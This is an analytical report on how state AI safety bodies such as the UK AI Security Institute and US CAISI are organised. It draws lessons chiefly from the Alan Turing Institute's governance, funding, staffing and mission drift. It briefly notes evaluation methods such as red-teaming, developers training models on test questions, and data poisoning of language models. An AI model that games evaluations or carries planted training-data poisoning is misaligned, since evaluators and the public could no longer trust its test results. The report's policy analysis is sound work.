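# What national data science institutes teach about building effective state AI safety bodies

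## What state AI safety bodies do and why older institutes are a useful comparison

A state AI safety body is a publicly funded organisation whose main job is to test advanced AI models and advise government on their risks. The British government set up the first in April 2023, as a taskforce that soon became the AI Safety Institute and was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The United States announced its own in November 2023, and about ten governments now have such a body or something close to it. None has operated for four years yet, so there is little evidence of how well their designs work over time.

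Governments have run related institutions for much longer than they have run AI safety bodies. Several founded national institutes for data science and AI in the 2000s and 2010s, and before that they ran laboratories that tested products, buildings and weapons. Those organisations have been through changes of government, budget cuts, scandals and mergers, which the AI safety bodies are only beginning to face.

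### Frontier models and how evaluators test them

The AI bodies concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, explain a chemical reaction and draft a letter without being built specifically for any of these tasks, so nobody can list in advance everything it can do. Models also don't stay at the frontier for long. In 2026, the AI Security Institute compared models' cyber capabilities and found that two recent models anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A dangerous ability that one company can restrict today may therefore be widely available half a year later.

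Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before its developer releases it. In *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, Kore and Dhawan describe four kinds of test. Automated assessments score a model's answers on large sets of tasks. In red-teaming, experts try to make the model produce harmful output. Uplift studies measure how much more a person can do with the model than without it, including in attempts at misuse. Agent evaluations record what the model does when it has some freedom to act on its own.

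AISI does not declare any model safe, because the science of testing models has no settled standards yet. Kore and Dhawan also report two objections to such testing from researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. Developers can train a model on the test questions, and a small change to a product can shift its behaviour unpredictably, so findings on one version may not hold for the next. These are problems with the testing methods, and a better-designed organisation would still face them.

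### What the job requires

The American road-safety agency crash-tests cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards. An AI evaluator usually has no binding standards to apply, and it depends on the developer for access to the model. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) also draws this contrast with car safety.

Only the developer has a model before its release, so most state bodies rely on voluntary access, which the developer grants by agreement and can withdraw because no law requires it. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, obtained promises of early access from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The American body works the same way. It has added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers*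 (2026). The alternative is for the legislature to give the body statutory powers, such as the power to demand access or information.

When access is voluntary, much depends on whether developers think the evaluator does good work. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 brief from a Brussels think tank, reports that some developers said they chose to work with AISI because it did the best work, not because it came first. This is anecdotal, and the companies have a reason to speak well of their tester. It is still plausible that developers choose evaluators for the quality of their work, but companies that can choose who tests them can also drop an evaluator whose findings they dislike.

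To do good work, state AI safety bodies need people whom AI developers also want to hire, at salaries that governments rarely match. Kore and Dhawan list joint appointments with universities, rotating fellowships, and research sabbaticals from industry as ways around this problem. A sabbatical can be a secondment, in which someone works at one organisation while remaining employed by another. Seconded staff bring current expertise, but it may be unclear where their loyalty lies. AISI has gone furthest in direct hiring. It reports more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and credits a special structure within government that lets it "operate like a startup".

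State AI safety bodies need to work quickly because developers decide when models are released, and a warning that arrives a month after release has lost most of its use. The bodies also need to be set up quickly. CFG counted 74 days from the start of the American institute's set-up to the hiring of a head of AI safety, while the EU's AI Office had gone more than 104 days without a head for its safety unit or a chief scientist. CFG argues that new organisations move faster than those that grow out of old ones. But it also reports that Singapore built on an existing centre and had already red-teamed a frontier model, so the age of the organisation cannot be the whole explanation.

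AI safety bodies have to keep some of their work secret. Test questions about pathogens are dangerous in the wrong hands, and developers can train their models on any questions that become public. The Canadian AI Safety Institute proposes that evaluators be as open as they can about their aims and methods, but withhold sensitive data on weapons and cyberattacks and the details of techniques that defeat a model's safeguards, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That rule seems workable for methods, but results are harder because outsiders who cannot see them must trust the evaluator. By November 2026 the American body had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

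An evaluator also needs the trust of companies and ministers. Companies must trust it with unreleased products and trade secrets. Ministers must trust its judgement even when a finding is unwelcome, for instance when it concerns a firm whose investment they have been seeking. Working closely with developers helps an evaluator gain companies' trust but can damage ministers' trust in its judgement.

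### The bodies that exist in late 2026

Five of the bodies sit inside a ministry or its equivalent.

- **United Kingdom.** AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke that department up. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigns AISI to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government.
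- **European Union.** The AI Office is part of the European Commission's directorate for communications networks and technology, and enforces the EU's AI Act.
- **Canada.** The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 within the federal industry ministry.
- **Australia.** The government announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025 and placed it in the industry department.
- **India.** The IndiaAI Safety Institute, announced in January 2025, comes under the electronics and IT ministry's AI programme and parcels out its work to universities and other partners.

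The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In the second half of 2026 it was renamed again, to the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The short name US CAISI is used below because most of the body's record dates from before the latest change, and to distinguish it from the Canadian institute with the same initials.

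Three Asian bodies belong to technical agencies or research institutes. Japan's AI Safety Institute is part of the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency and works on how to design and carry out evaluations. South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large state-funded laboratory. Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, its AI safety institute. The government's media and technology regulator supports the centre.

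France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) is a network of existing organisations, including the computer science institute Inria and the national measurement and testing laboratory. It is not a separate legal entity.

The EU's AI Office fits the definition least well. CFG argued in 2024 that it was not an AI safety institute at all, because the Commission had designed it to enforce a law and later gave it the safety role. CFG has a point about the Office's main job, but the Office has legal powers the other bodies lack, so it is the closest thing to a test of whether an evaluator can also be a regulator.

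Most of these bodies meet in a network that governments agreed to create in Seoul in May 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members in July 2026 were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. India was not a member. The network and its British and American members have dropped "safety" from their names, while the Canadian, Japanese and Singaporean members have kept it.

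### How a research institute differs from an evaluator

A national data science institute exists to make a country better at data science. It pays for research, trains doctoral students and young researchers, and brings together universities, companies and government departments. A typical example is the Alan Turing Institute (the Turing), which the UK founded in 2015 as its national institute for data science and later extended to AI. Researchers at these institutes largely propose their own questions, other researchers judge the answers, and projects normally end in publication. An institute may be doing well even if half its projects produce nothing useful.

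An evaluator's work serves a decision that someone else has to make. For testing with limited resources, INESIA advises first establishing what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. Others set the question and the deadline, and part of the answer may have to remain confidential. An evaluator's errors also do more harm than a weak research paper, because a mistaken finding that a dangerous model is safe can help it reach the market. And an evaluator has to examine companies that a research institute would welcome as partners.

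The work of evaluators and research institutes still overlaps a good deal. There is no settled way to test a frontier model, and the international network completed its first guidance on good practice only in 2026, so evaluators must do research to develop their tests. AISI publishes in scientific journals as well as advising ministers. Both kinds of institution also recruit from the same small pool. A government designing an evaluator will therefore be tempted to copy a research institute, or to ask an existing one to take on the work, so it helps to know how such institutes have behaved.

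### Eight cases and five questions

Three of the cases are research institutes or groups of them: the Turing, which fell into a public crisis over its purpose and management in 2025; Canada's three AI institutes, in Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton; and Australia's NICTA, a national centre for information technology research, with its successor Data61. Three more are older government laboratories or groups of them. The US National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, tested products for the government. The Building Research Establishment did similar work for British construction and was later privatised. The third case is a group of American laboratories, several of them for nuclear weapons, that universities and companies run under contract. The last two cases are AISI and US CAISI.

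The same five questions apply to each body, starting with who governs it. An arm's-length body is a public organisation that ministers fund but do not run day to day, usually with a board between the director and the minister. AISI lacks this separation, which is why a reshuffle could move it within days. Being near the centre of government also has advantages. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, recalls that the Government Digital Service, set up in 2011 to put public services online, could make reluctant departments cooperate because the Cabinet Office backed it. The details to look for are who appoints and dismisses the head, and who can block a report's publication.

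A university consortium is an institute that several universities jointly own or govern, and for which they supply much of the staff. This gives a new institute researchers and standing from its first day. It also gives control to organisations that have their own departments to fund and may compete with the institute for the same grants.

One point of comparison is how an organisation gets its mission and whether it keeps to it. Mission drift is a gradual move away from the purpose an organisation was set up for, or the accumulation of purposes without choosing among them. The second kind can be present from the start in an organisation's list of duties. For example, NIST directs US CAISI to assess models for biological, chemical and cyber risks, which calls for a neutral examiner, but also to act as an advocate by guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies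 by foreign governments".

An institute's ability to pay and keep its staff depends partly on salary rules and partly on the kind of money behind the salaries. Core funding pays for running an institution as a whole, rather than for one project or client. An institute with little core funding can offer few permanent posts, and its senior people spend their time looking for the next contract.

Companies can sponsor a state AI safety body, buy its services, supply its computing power or own the systems it tests, and sometimes they do several of these at once. These ties create a risk of capture, in which the body comes to serve those it funds, tests or depends on instead of the public. An evaluator that takes no fee from developers is still at risk if it cannot work without their goodwill.

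### The limits of comparing cases

The eight cases are too few for statistical analysis and are not a random sample. Some are included because they went wrong. Failures are better documented because they lead to inquiries, audits and parliamentary hearings, while a laboratory that did sound work for fifty years may leave little beyond its annual reports. A reader who saw only these cases would overestimate how often such institutions fail. All eight come from four English-speaking countries with similar traditions of government, so they offer little guidance on the Japanese, French or Singaporean models.

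Causes are hard to separate even within one case. CFG attributed AISI's early lead to talent, political backing, a flexible structure and access to information from developers. AISI also had far more money than its American counterpart. It gained these advantages at about the same time, and there is no otherwise similar institute that had the money without the prime minister's support to compare it with.

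The tasks also differ. A battery additive or a roof beam stays the same while a laboratory tests it, and the tester can buy another in a shop. A frontier model may change between testing and release, and testers can get it only from its developer. Staff at the older laboratories also had no nearby employers offering several times their pay, as AI developers do now. The weapons laboratories and the two AI bodies are therefore better guides than the building researchers on secrecy and on how developers' money draws staff away.

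Success is hard to measure in any of these organisations, especially an evaluator. Kore and Dhawan suggest looking at influence on policy, changes in company practice and contributions to science. An evaluator could do well on all three and still miss a dangerous model. It could also give a private warning that a developer acts on, without any public evidence of its effect. The cases are more useful for showing how particular arrangements, such as a board filled by the owners or a target for outside income, changed what people did. Where people behaved the same way under the same arrangement in a 1950s standards laboratory and a 2020s data science institute, the arrangement is a more likely cause than the period or the personalities.

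## How the Alan Turing Institute was owned, funded and staffed

Five universities and a research council owned the Turing. The universities also lent it many of its senior researchers and received a large share of the grants it gave out. The founders agreed this arrangement in 2015, and the Turing did not change the part that dealt with control until 2024.

### From a Budget promise to a joint venture

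In his March 2014 Budget, George Osborne, then chancellor of the exchequer, promised £42 million over five years for a data science institute named after Alan Turing. The official announcement gave it broad aims, such as working with other big-data projects and attracting talent and investment from around the world. *How not to build an AI Institute* (Chalmers, 2025) traces most of the Turing's later trouble to this period. Alex Chalmers, an editor at the magazine *Works in Progress*, interviewed current and former staff, academics, research funders and civil servants, and quotes them anonymously.

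The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public body that funds university research and postgraduate training, was responsible for setting up the institute. In July 2014 it invited universities to express an interest. More than 20 applied, and the council chose Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, University College London (UCL) and Warwick. Each university contributed £5 million, according to Computer Weekly, which added £25 million to the government's £42 million. The Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity, offered another £10 million for research. The five universities and the council announced a joint venture agreement in March 2015 and finalised it in July, and the Turing began work in rented space at the British Library in London.

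Chalmers attributes the choice of universities to how Britain funds research. About 80% of its research and development outside business has gone through universities, compared with 40–60% in many comparable countries, so few other organisations were large enough to take on a national institute. A senior academic told him that the council wanted the institute without long-term responsibility for funding and governing it. This is one person's interpretation of the council's motives, but it is consistent with a plan that provided funding for five years and left later arrangements unsettled. In a later article, Chalmers (2025) puts more of the blame on the coalition government of 2010–15, which in his view handed science policy to universities and research councils instead of building its own capabilities.

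Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist, took part from July 2014 and sat on the committee that planned the first research programme. *Ten Years of Turing* (Crowcroft, 2025) describes the initial set-up as "exclusive, and fragmented at same time", because most universities were outside it and the five inside were competitors, most of which held something back. Cambridge, for example, kept its health research out. Imperial College London, an obvious candidate, declined to become a partner. Crowcroft adds that the sums on offer were too small to change how the universities behaved, so they took part mostly for reputation.

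The Turing began to admit more universities in November 2017, starting with Leeds, Manchester, Newcastle and Queen Mary University of London. Alan Wilson, then chief executive, attributed the expansion to "our role as a national institute" (quoted by Oxford Mathematics). Birmingham and Exeter followed, and Southampton and Bristol joined in April 2018, bringing the number of partners to 13 (University of Southampton, 2018). The eight newcomers paid the same £1 million a year as the founders but did not get the founders' rights. It was 2023 before the Turing opened a network to any British university with an interest in the field. Cambridge is now an ordinary member of that network, according to the Cambridge Centre for Data-Driven Discovery's *The Alan Turing Institute*.

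### A veto for every trustee

The Turing is a charity, and its trustees are its board of directors. Under the joint venture agreement, each of the six founders (the five universities and the research council) appointed one trustee, and these appointees always had to be in the majority. The founders also kept the right to choose the chair. According to the annual report of the Alan Turing Institute (2022), in July 2021 the trustees had to ask the founders for permission to run the search for a new chair. They also needed the founders' approval to limit the founders' representatives to six years on the board.

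EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), a five-yearly review by an independent panel that examined the Turing in 2023, also found that the agreement involved the board in operational decisions and let any one trustee block them. This meant that a single university's appointee could stop a decision about the institute's daily running. Boards normally set the strategy, appoint the chief executive and check the results, and leave the daily running to managers.

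The panel reported that decisions had been slow and difficult as a result, though it gave no example of a vetoed proposal. There may have been few, because managers who know that any owner can block a plan tend not to propose plans that an owner would dislike, such as closing a programme led by one of that owner's professors. A veto can therefore prevent change without anyone using it, and an outside reviewer would find little evidence of this.

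Chalmers writes that the five universities held the majority of seats, but the rule in the Turing's own report gave the majority to six founders, including the research council. This matters because the council, which later demanded reform, had been a party to the agreement from the start.

The founding universities kept their control of the Turing after they stopped funding it. In October 2020 the Turing cut each university partner's contribution from £1 million a year to £300,000. The original grants ended in 2021, and after that the board agreed reduced payments, first for a year and then up to March 2023. By the time of the review the founders no longer provided core funding, and the panel thought their privileges hard to justify. But the privileges were still part of the constitutional documents. Auditors who worked alongside the panel noted that changing these would take negotiation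 with the founders, so the founders had to agree to any loss of their own power.

The panel advised the research council to press for change by withholding further core funding until the Turing had a new constitution or a clear timetable for one. In March 2024, Jean Innes, who had become chief executive in 2023, announced that the Turing had "significantly updated and streamlined" the documents, in line with the council's and the panel's requirements. By then, more than three years had passed since the universities stopped paying in full. An expiry date on founders' rights in the 2015 agreement, or a rule tying votes to current contributions, would have made the negotiation unnecessary.

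### What the universities paid in and got back

Chalmers writes that the partner universities expected their money back "with interest". Each named a liaison director as its contact with the Turing. He says the director's real job was to win as much research money as possible for the home university. A former insider told him that the founders were both "customers and suppliers". He reports that the five founders each paid in £1 million in 2017 and made a good return. By his figures, the founders paid in £5 million in 2019 and received £9.8 million in grants, while the newer partners paid in £8 million and received less than £4 million.

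The audited accounts of the Alan Turing Institute (2021) allow a partial check, because they list grants by recipient for two financial years. Adding up the entries gives these totals:

| Year to March | Universities | Paid in | Grants awarded to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Five founders | £5.0m | £8.0m |
| 2020 | Newer partners | £8.0m | £7.1m |
| 2021 | Five founders | £1.6m | £5.2m |
| 2021 | Newer partners | £4.8m | £3.1m |

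The grants to newer partners leave out Bristol, which the accounts do not list by name.

The founders did better than the newcomers in both years, as Chalmers claims, but the gap in the first year was much smaller than he reports. His "2019" may be the financial year that ended in March 2019. The newer universities had only just joined by then and had little time to win grants, which would explain most of the discrepancy.

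There are other reasons for caution. A separate note in the accounts, on dealings with the Turing's owners, puts the founders' grants at only £4.9 million in the year to March 2020 and £4.1 million in the year after. On that count, the founders received roughly as much as they paid in during the first of those years. The accounts also record the whole cost of a grant in the year it was awarded, though the work can last up to three years, so figures for a single year can mislead. Founder status also did not determine how much each university received. In the year to March 2020, Exeter received £2.2 million and Leeds £1.8 million, more than any founder except Warwick.

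Over the two years, the founders paid in £6.6 million and received awards of between £9.0 million and £13.2 million, depending on which note one uses. The newer partners paid in £12.8 million and received about £10.3 million. Chalmers is right that the founders received more than they paid in, but he probably overstates how much more. He calls this gain a "profit", which is a little unfair because a university has to do the research that a grant pays for.

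The circular flow of money seems a more serious problem than how much anyone gained. In the year to March 2020 universities supplied £13 million of the Turing's £36 million income, and the Turing awarded at least £15 million to the same universities. Half of its spending that year went on grants to other institutions. The panel did not accuse anyone of steering grants. But when the recipients appoint most of the board, they have a reason to prefer many modest grants that give each of them something to one large programme that only two or three could lead. Universities would have the same incentive if they governed a state AI safety body that shared out its evaluation work among them.

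### Part-time fellows and full-time engineers

Academics who became Turing fellows or led Turing programmes remained employed by their universities and often gave the Turing no more than a couple of days a week. Chalmers calls the result a "virtual institute". A former staff member told him it was "a set of sole traders" with little incentive to collaborate, and that some fellows treated the place as "a fancy coffee room". A research funder asked why anyone would set up an institution without intending to build an institutional culture.

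These are the views of people willing to complain to a critic, and some fellows clearly did contribute. Still, a fellow's promotion, students and pension came from the university, so most people would have put the university first when the two employers' needs clashed.

The Turing relied heavily on other institutions' staff in its early years. It then became a sizeable employer itself, though for several years it was still constituted like a club. Its accounts show that in the year to March 2020 it had an average of 182 employees, 102 of them in research or research support. It spent £10.7 million on staff, including £1.0 million on secondments, and £17.3 million on grants to other institutions. The following year it spent more on staff (£13.3 million) than on grants (£12.7 million). Open Charities' *THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE* lists 433 employees for the year to March 2025.

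Staff dividing their working time also made the accounts harder to audit. Auditors from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the research council's parent body, found that staff did not fill in timesheets consistently. The auditors could place little reliance on the staff costs charged for anyone who worked less than full time on a single UKRI project. Eight years after the Turing opened, the review panel asked it to say what balance it wanted between core staff and more transient people, such as seconded academics and visiting fellows, and how it would manage conflicts of interest in every kind of role.

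The Research Engineering Group was staffed differently, with software engineers and data scientists whom the Turing employed full time and assigned to projects across the institute. Crowcroft traces the idea to meetings before the opening, when the founders were reviewing their skills. Cleaning and preparing data took about 90% of the effort in a typical project, and professors were not the right people to do it. An ordinary research grant pays for one project, so university departments often struggle to keep such engineers once the project ends. A central group can move them to the next one, and they bring their tools and methods with them.

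The panel singled out the engineers, together with a smaller group working on research tools and practices, as a resource "that no university and few commercial firms could match". Crowcroft considers the engineering group a real innovation, which its creators achieved despite the partnership model.

An evaluator would need staff employed on the same terms as the institute's engineers for most of its work. If a developer offers a model for testing ten days before release, a fellow who works two days a week would miss most of that time. Part-time academics could still help design tests in advance or advise on specialist subjects such as virology.

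### Contracts with industry

From 2016 the Turing took on work with companies. It forecast demand for flights with British Airways, worked on detecting telecoms fraud with Accenture, and helped Samsung improve its recommendations of Android games. Chalmers asks why a national institute was doing this work when the companies could have hired consultants or commissioned academics directly, though he does not question the quality of the work. He calls the Turing a "taxpayer-subsidised technology consultancy" that could undercut commercial rivals because public money covered its overheads and academics' day rates were low, while also benefiting from a famous name. According to a former member of staff, pressure from the universities to bring in returns meant the institute would "go where the money is".

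The accounts partly support this. In the year to March 2021, the number of staff working on business partnerships rose from 28 to 51, about a fifth of all employees. But income from companies was modest. The two firms listed as strategic partners, Accenture and HSBC, provided £0.1 million of the institute's £36 million total income in the year to March 2020, and £2.4 million of £37 million the year after. The accounts combine money from other companies with money from charities and government departments under "other research grants", which came to £3.5 million and £4.0 million in those years.

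Contract income grew quickly after that, and the main customer was the state. The Charity Commission's *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE* shows the Turing's trading income rising from £3.2 million in the year to March 2021 to £15.6 million in the year to March 2025. Over the same period, its income from government contracts rose from £2.9 million to £12.9 million. Much of the early contract work was for the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, through a subsidiary that handled defence and security. The description of the Turing as a consultancy for airlines and phone makers therefore fits its first years better than its later ones.

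It is harder to establish how far the contracts changed the Turing's priorities. The panel found that the Turing sensibly limited its number of industrial partners but had no strategy for choosing them, and thought that its dealings with users of research favoured local and established connections. It warned that each partner would bring its own priorities and restrictions, and that defence work might conflict with the Turing's work on responsible innovation. In 2021–22 the trustees had closed the board that oversaw commercial development. They had also stood down the scientific advisory board, whose members had served six years, and planned to recruit a new one later. An institute with a firm research plan can turn down contracts that don't fit it, but for a time the Turing had less outside scientific advice to help it draw one up.

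In 2018–19 DeepMind, the London company that now builds Google's frontier models, gave the Turing £1 million for its work on safe and ethical AI. The Aphorism Foundation gave the same amount. Nothing suggests that DeepMind asked for anything in return, and the donation was unremarkable for a research institute. But a state AI safety body that took such a donation from a company whose models it tests would invite doubts about every favourable result.

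### The five-year review and its four conditions

The review panel worked from May to December 2023. Nick Jennings, vice-chancellor of Loughborough University, chaired it, and six other external members came from universities, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the transport department and a quantum technology body. None was listed as being from a founding university or an AI developer. The panel read the Turing's documents and interviewed about 60 people, more than half of whom held posts at the Turing or sat on its boards. Two UKRI audits, one of governance and one of spending, ran at the same time.

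The research council provided the secretariat and an adviser on the panel, though it was a founder of the Turing with a seat on its board. The panel was therefore better placed to judge the universities than to judge the council. It still criticised the council, which began awarding core funding one year at a time after the first five years. The panel called this change "detrimental" because the Turing could not plan ahead, or start a programme lasting several years without taking a serious risk. The panel wanted core funding to run for at least five years, which it thought would help the Turing recruit and keep staff.

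Reviewers found weaknesses in the Turing's own financial management. The panel could not tell from the Turing's documents how it had used the core grant, and received no projections for the next five years. The spending audit resulted in an opinion of "limited assurance". The council shared some of the fault, because the Turing had followed its guidance on accounting for core spending and the two had agreed a temporary flat rate for overheads.

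The governance auditors reported a good system with room for improvement, while the panel wanted the structure to "change fundamentally". Both could be right, because they examined different things. The auditors checked whether the Turing managed its risks and controls properly, which on the whole it did, and the panel asked whose interests the board served.

The evidence on the Turing's work for government was mixed. Some departments trusted it and valued the staff it placed with them, but others told the panel that it could not always respond in the way or at the speed they needed. Chalmers reports an extreme case in which a former official requested technical analysis during the Covid pandemic and waited 18 months for it, by which time it was no use. The official thought a competent team could have done the work in one month. This account comes from a single anonymous source, but the departments'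 complaints to the panel make it more plausible. The panel did, however, praise a health data laboratory that the Turing ran with the Royal Statistical Society during the pandemic to answer questions that mattered for policy.

The panel concluded that advising ministers needs "a different staffing and operational model" from research, one that can respond quickly. It left open whether the Turing should take on the role. While the panel was deliberating, the government was building a separate body to advise on frontier AI, the taskforce that became AISI. The panel interviewed one of the taskforce's members.

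The panel set four conditions for further core funding:

- a new governance structure, by the end of 2024, that would let the Turing act independently and in the interests of the whole country;
- a clear account of what its new strategy, Turing 2.0, would do and achieve;
- an implementation plan with objectives, a timetable, and a list of the activities it would stop or start;
- a financial plan for the next five years.

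The last three were due in March 2024. The panel advised that the Turing should receive at least £15 million a year, its current level, if it met the conditions. The government settled on £20 million a year for five years, according to UKRI's *£100 million investment in The Alan Turing Institute announced*. The government had already announced the money when Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance 'not fit for purpose'* (2024) reported the panel's criticisms on 24 April. Crowcroft complains that the review came two years late and that its report was "badly ambiguous".

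The panel recommended that the funders not use the model, processes and governance of the Turing's set-up again, for this institute or any other, without understanding the implications. It acknowledged that the founding universities had contributed a great deal in the early years. The Turing probably started faster as a consortium than it would have as a new laboratory with no staff. The advice applies more to the later years, when the arrangements that had brought the founders in made it difficult to give anyone else a say.

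### The case for the Turing

The panel that criticised the Turing's structure praised its research. It cited Project Bluebird, in which the Turing and Britain's air traffic control company developed an AI system that could control a section of airspace in live trials. It also cited IceNet, which predicts Arctic sea ice six months ahead with far less computing than older methods. More than 1,000 people had taken part in the Turing's study groups, in which doctoral students worked on problems brought by companies, charities and public bodies.

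Industrial and foreign partners valued the Turing as a "one-stop shop". Through a single contact they could reach academics at several universities and set up a joint project with them, which no single university is well placed to offer. The panel agreed that this was an asset for the country. It also wanted more help for any suitable university to build its own partnerships, which it saw as different from giving companies access to academics connected with the Turing. Some academics without ties to the Turing saw it as a competitor for grants, with the advantage of the national name.

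Crowcroft further defends the Turing's record in a blog post, *How to reform a National AI Institute?* (2025), written when ministers were pressing it to concentrate on defence. He writes that commercial partners from banking and pharmaceuticals kept coming back, each paying about £1 million a year. That is decent evidence that they found the work useful, but it doesn't answer Chalmers's question about why a national institute should do it, because a good consultancy also has returning clients.

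Crowcroft's point about recruitment is stronger. He writes that the Turing hired very good postdoctoral researchers and engineers while Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and others were hiring in the same city, and that salaries at such companies started at three or four times as much. He credits the Turing's interesting problems and open way of working. Crowcroft is hardly neutral, but the panel was also impressed by the people it met, and the workforce grew by more than 80% between 2021 and 2025. An AI safety body can also offer interesting problems, but it cannot work as openly.

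The defender and the critic largely agree about how the institute should have been set up. Crowcroft says he would have put it outside London, opened membership to all universities from the first day, given it a proper advisory board, and secured steady long-term funding like that of Germany's Max Planck institutes and France's Inria. He would also have given the Turing its own computers. He recalls that Edinburgh lost the chance to build an early language model because of the "cost of storage" for a few terabytes of text.

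Chalmers and Crowcroft disagree about who was to blame. Chalmers thinks universities were the wrong owners and should play a smaller part. Crowcroft blames the "broken" partnership model that the funders imposed and money that arrived in "dribs and drabs". Admitting eight more universities in 2017 and 2018 did not test Crowcroft's remedy, because the new members did not share the founders' control.

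Chalmers's best evidence is the defence and security programme, which had its own team and research agenda and operated independently within the Turing. He considers it the most successful and least academic part of the institute, and Crowcroft also calls it strong. But distance from the universities was not its only advantage, because it also had patrons in the intelligence agencies who knew what they wanted and kept paying for it. The research engineers are a useful comparison because they had no such patron and worked with academics on all kinds of projects, inside an institute that universities controlled. Like the defence programme, they had their own team, and both sides' accounts of the fellows suggest that the rest of the Turing did not.

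## How the Alan Turing Institute's mission changed from 2015 to 2026

The Alan Turing Institute opened in 2015 as a national centre for data science. It later took on AI, ethics, public policy, health and the environment, and it was running 101 projects when it announced closures in 2025. By April 2026 its main funder wanted it to have a single purpose, with national resilience, security and defence at the core.

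### From big data to three grand challenges

The idea for the institute came from the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister and in 2013 recommended a national centre for research on algorithms and data science. The fashionable term then was "big data", which meant the very large datasets that phones, sensors and websites had begun to produce, and the methods for finding patterns in them. AI was not yet part of the plan. Crowcroft recalls that he "knew nearly zero about AI" and spent his first year reading up on it.

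The Turing added AI to its remit in 2017, after a review of how to expand the British AI industry recommended this to the government. In the same year it began working with the Ministry of Defence and the intelligence agencies. Its researchers on ethics and public policy wrote guidance for public bodies on using AI safely. In 2022 it set up the AI Standards Hub with the national standards body and the National Physical Laboratory, to help British organisations take part in writing technical standards. In December 2024 the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, adopted a method from the Turing's ethics work for assessing the risks AI systems pose to human rights, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Impact* page.

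In March 2023 the Turing tried to bring order to all this with a five-year strategy, *Turing 2.0* (2023). It chose three "grand challenges": health, the environment and sustainability, and defence and national security. Each had to be a subject that involved a significant social or economic problem, that data science and AI could transform, and in which Britain had some lasting advantage, such as large collections of patient data. The Turing planned at least three narrower "missions" for each challenge, such as building software that could defend critical computer networks on its own.

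These tests could not have excluded much, because almost any large public problem is significant and a national institute can usually name a British strength. The Turing also kept a good deal outside the three challenges, including work on digital society and policy, training for business leaders, and a goal of informing public debate. Its mission drifted as commitments like these accumulated. The strategy has at least eight objectives, each with several "key results", and gives little indication of which work matters less.

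The Turing nevertheless had reason to think its grand challenges had approval. EPSRC published the five-year review with a reply in which the Turing took the panel's praise for its research as encouragement to go ahead with them. The government's £100 million followed in 2024.

### The charge that the Turing missed language models

Large language models, the basis of ChatGPT and its successors, learn from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. In 2023 the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's policy organisation, complained that official advisers had overlooked these models "until ChatGPT was headline news". It added that the latest AI strategies of the Turing, Cambridge University and the government made "little to no mention" of them. Chalmers quotes this passage, along with Martin Goodson, then of the Royal Statistical Society, who called the Turing "at best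 irrelevant to the development of modern AI in the UK". Chalmers's own explanation, in his later article, is that the Turing grew out of universities that had long been absent from pioneering AI research, and that it often got lost in politicised debates about ethics.

The Turing's strategy largely supports the Blair Institute's remark. The strategy appeared about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it mentions language models in only a handful of passages. One describes GPT-3 and ChatGPT as "increasingly pervasive", and another gives foundation models, the wider class that includes language models, as an example of nationally significant research. But none of the three grand challenges was about these models. The Turing planned its first new research cluster on digital twins, which are computer models that track a physical object or system. The emerging areas it promised to watch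 included quantum computing, financial services and manufacturing. It advertised AI UK, its annual conference, as covering subjects "ranging from online safety to climate and human rights", though an advertisement is weak evidence about a two-day programme with more than 100 sessions.

Failing to build language models is different from failing to warn about them, though the Turing's critics tend to treat the two as one. The Turing could not realistically have built a leading model. DeepMind spent about £1 billion a year before its merger with Google's other AI researchers, according to Times Higher Education's *Blair and Hague urge creation of new national AI laboratory*, while the Turing's entire income was less than £40 million. DeepMind produced most of the top AI papers by British-based researchers in 2020, so every British university fell short on this measure. An early, small model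 might have been affordable. Crowcroft's story about the storage costs that stopped Edinburgh suggests that somebody saw this possibility around 2015, though he gives it only a line.

The Turing could have warned ministers with very little effort. OpenAI had announced GPT-3 in 2020, and a few people who read the developers' papers closely could have explained where the work was heading. The usual defence, that nearly everyone was surprised, excuses the Turing less than it excuses a university, because the Turing offered the government "truly independent, impartial and trusted advice" in the same strategy, and governments employ advisers partly to be surprised less often. The Blair Institute's passage does support this defence by naming Cambridge and the government alongside the Turing.

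The Turing did catch up on language models. In September 2023 it submitted evidence to a parliamentary inquiry into large language models (Alan Turing Institute, 2023). Crowcroft's list of the Turing's highlights includes work on small language models and on poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model by planting material in its training data. But by then ministers could also get advice from the taskforce that became AISI.

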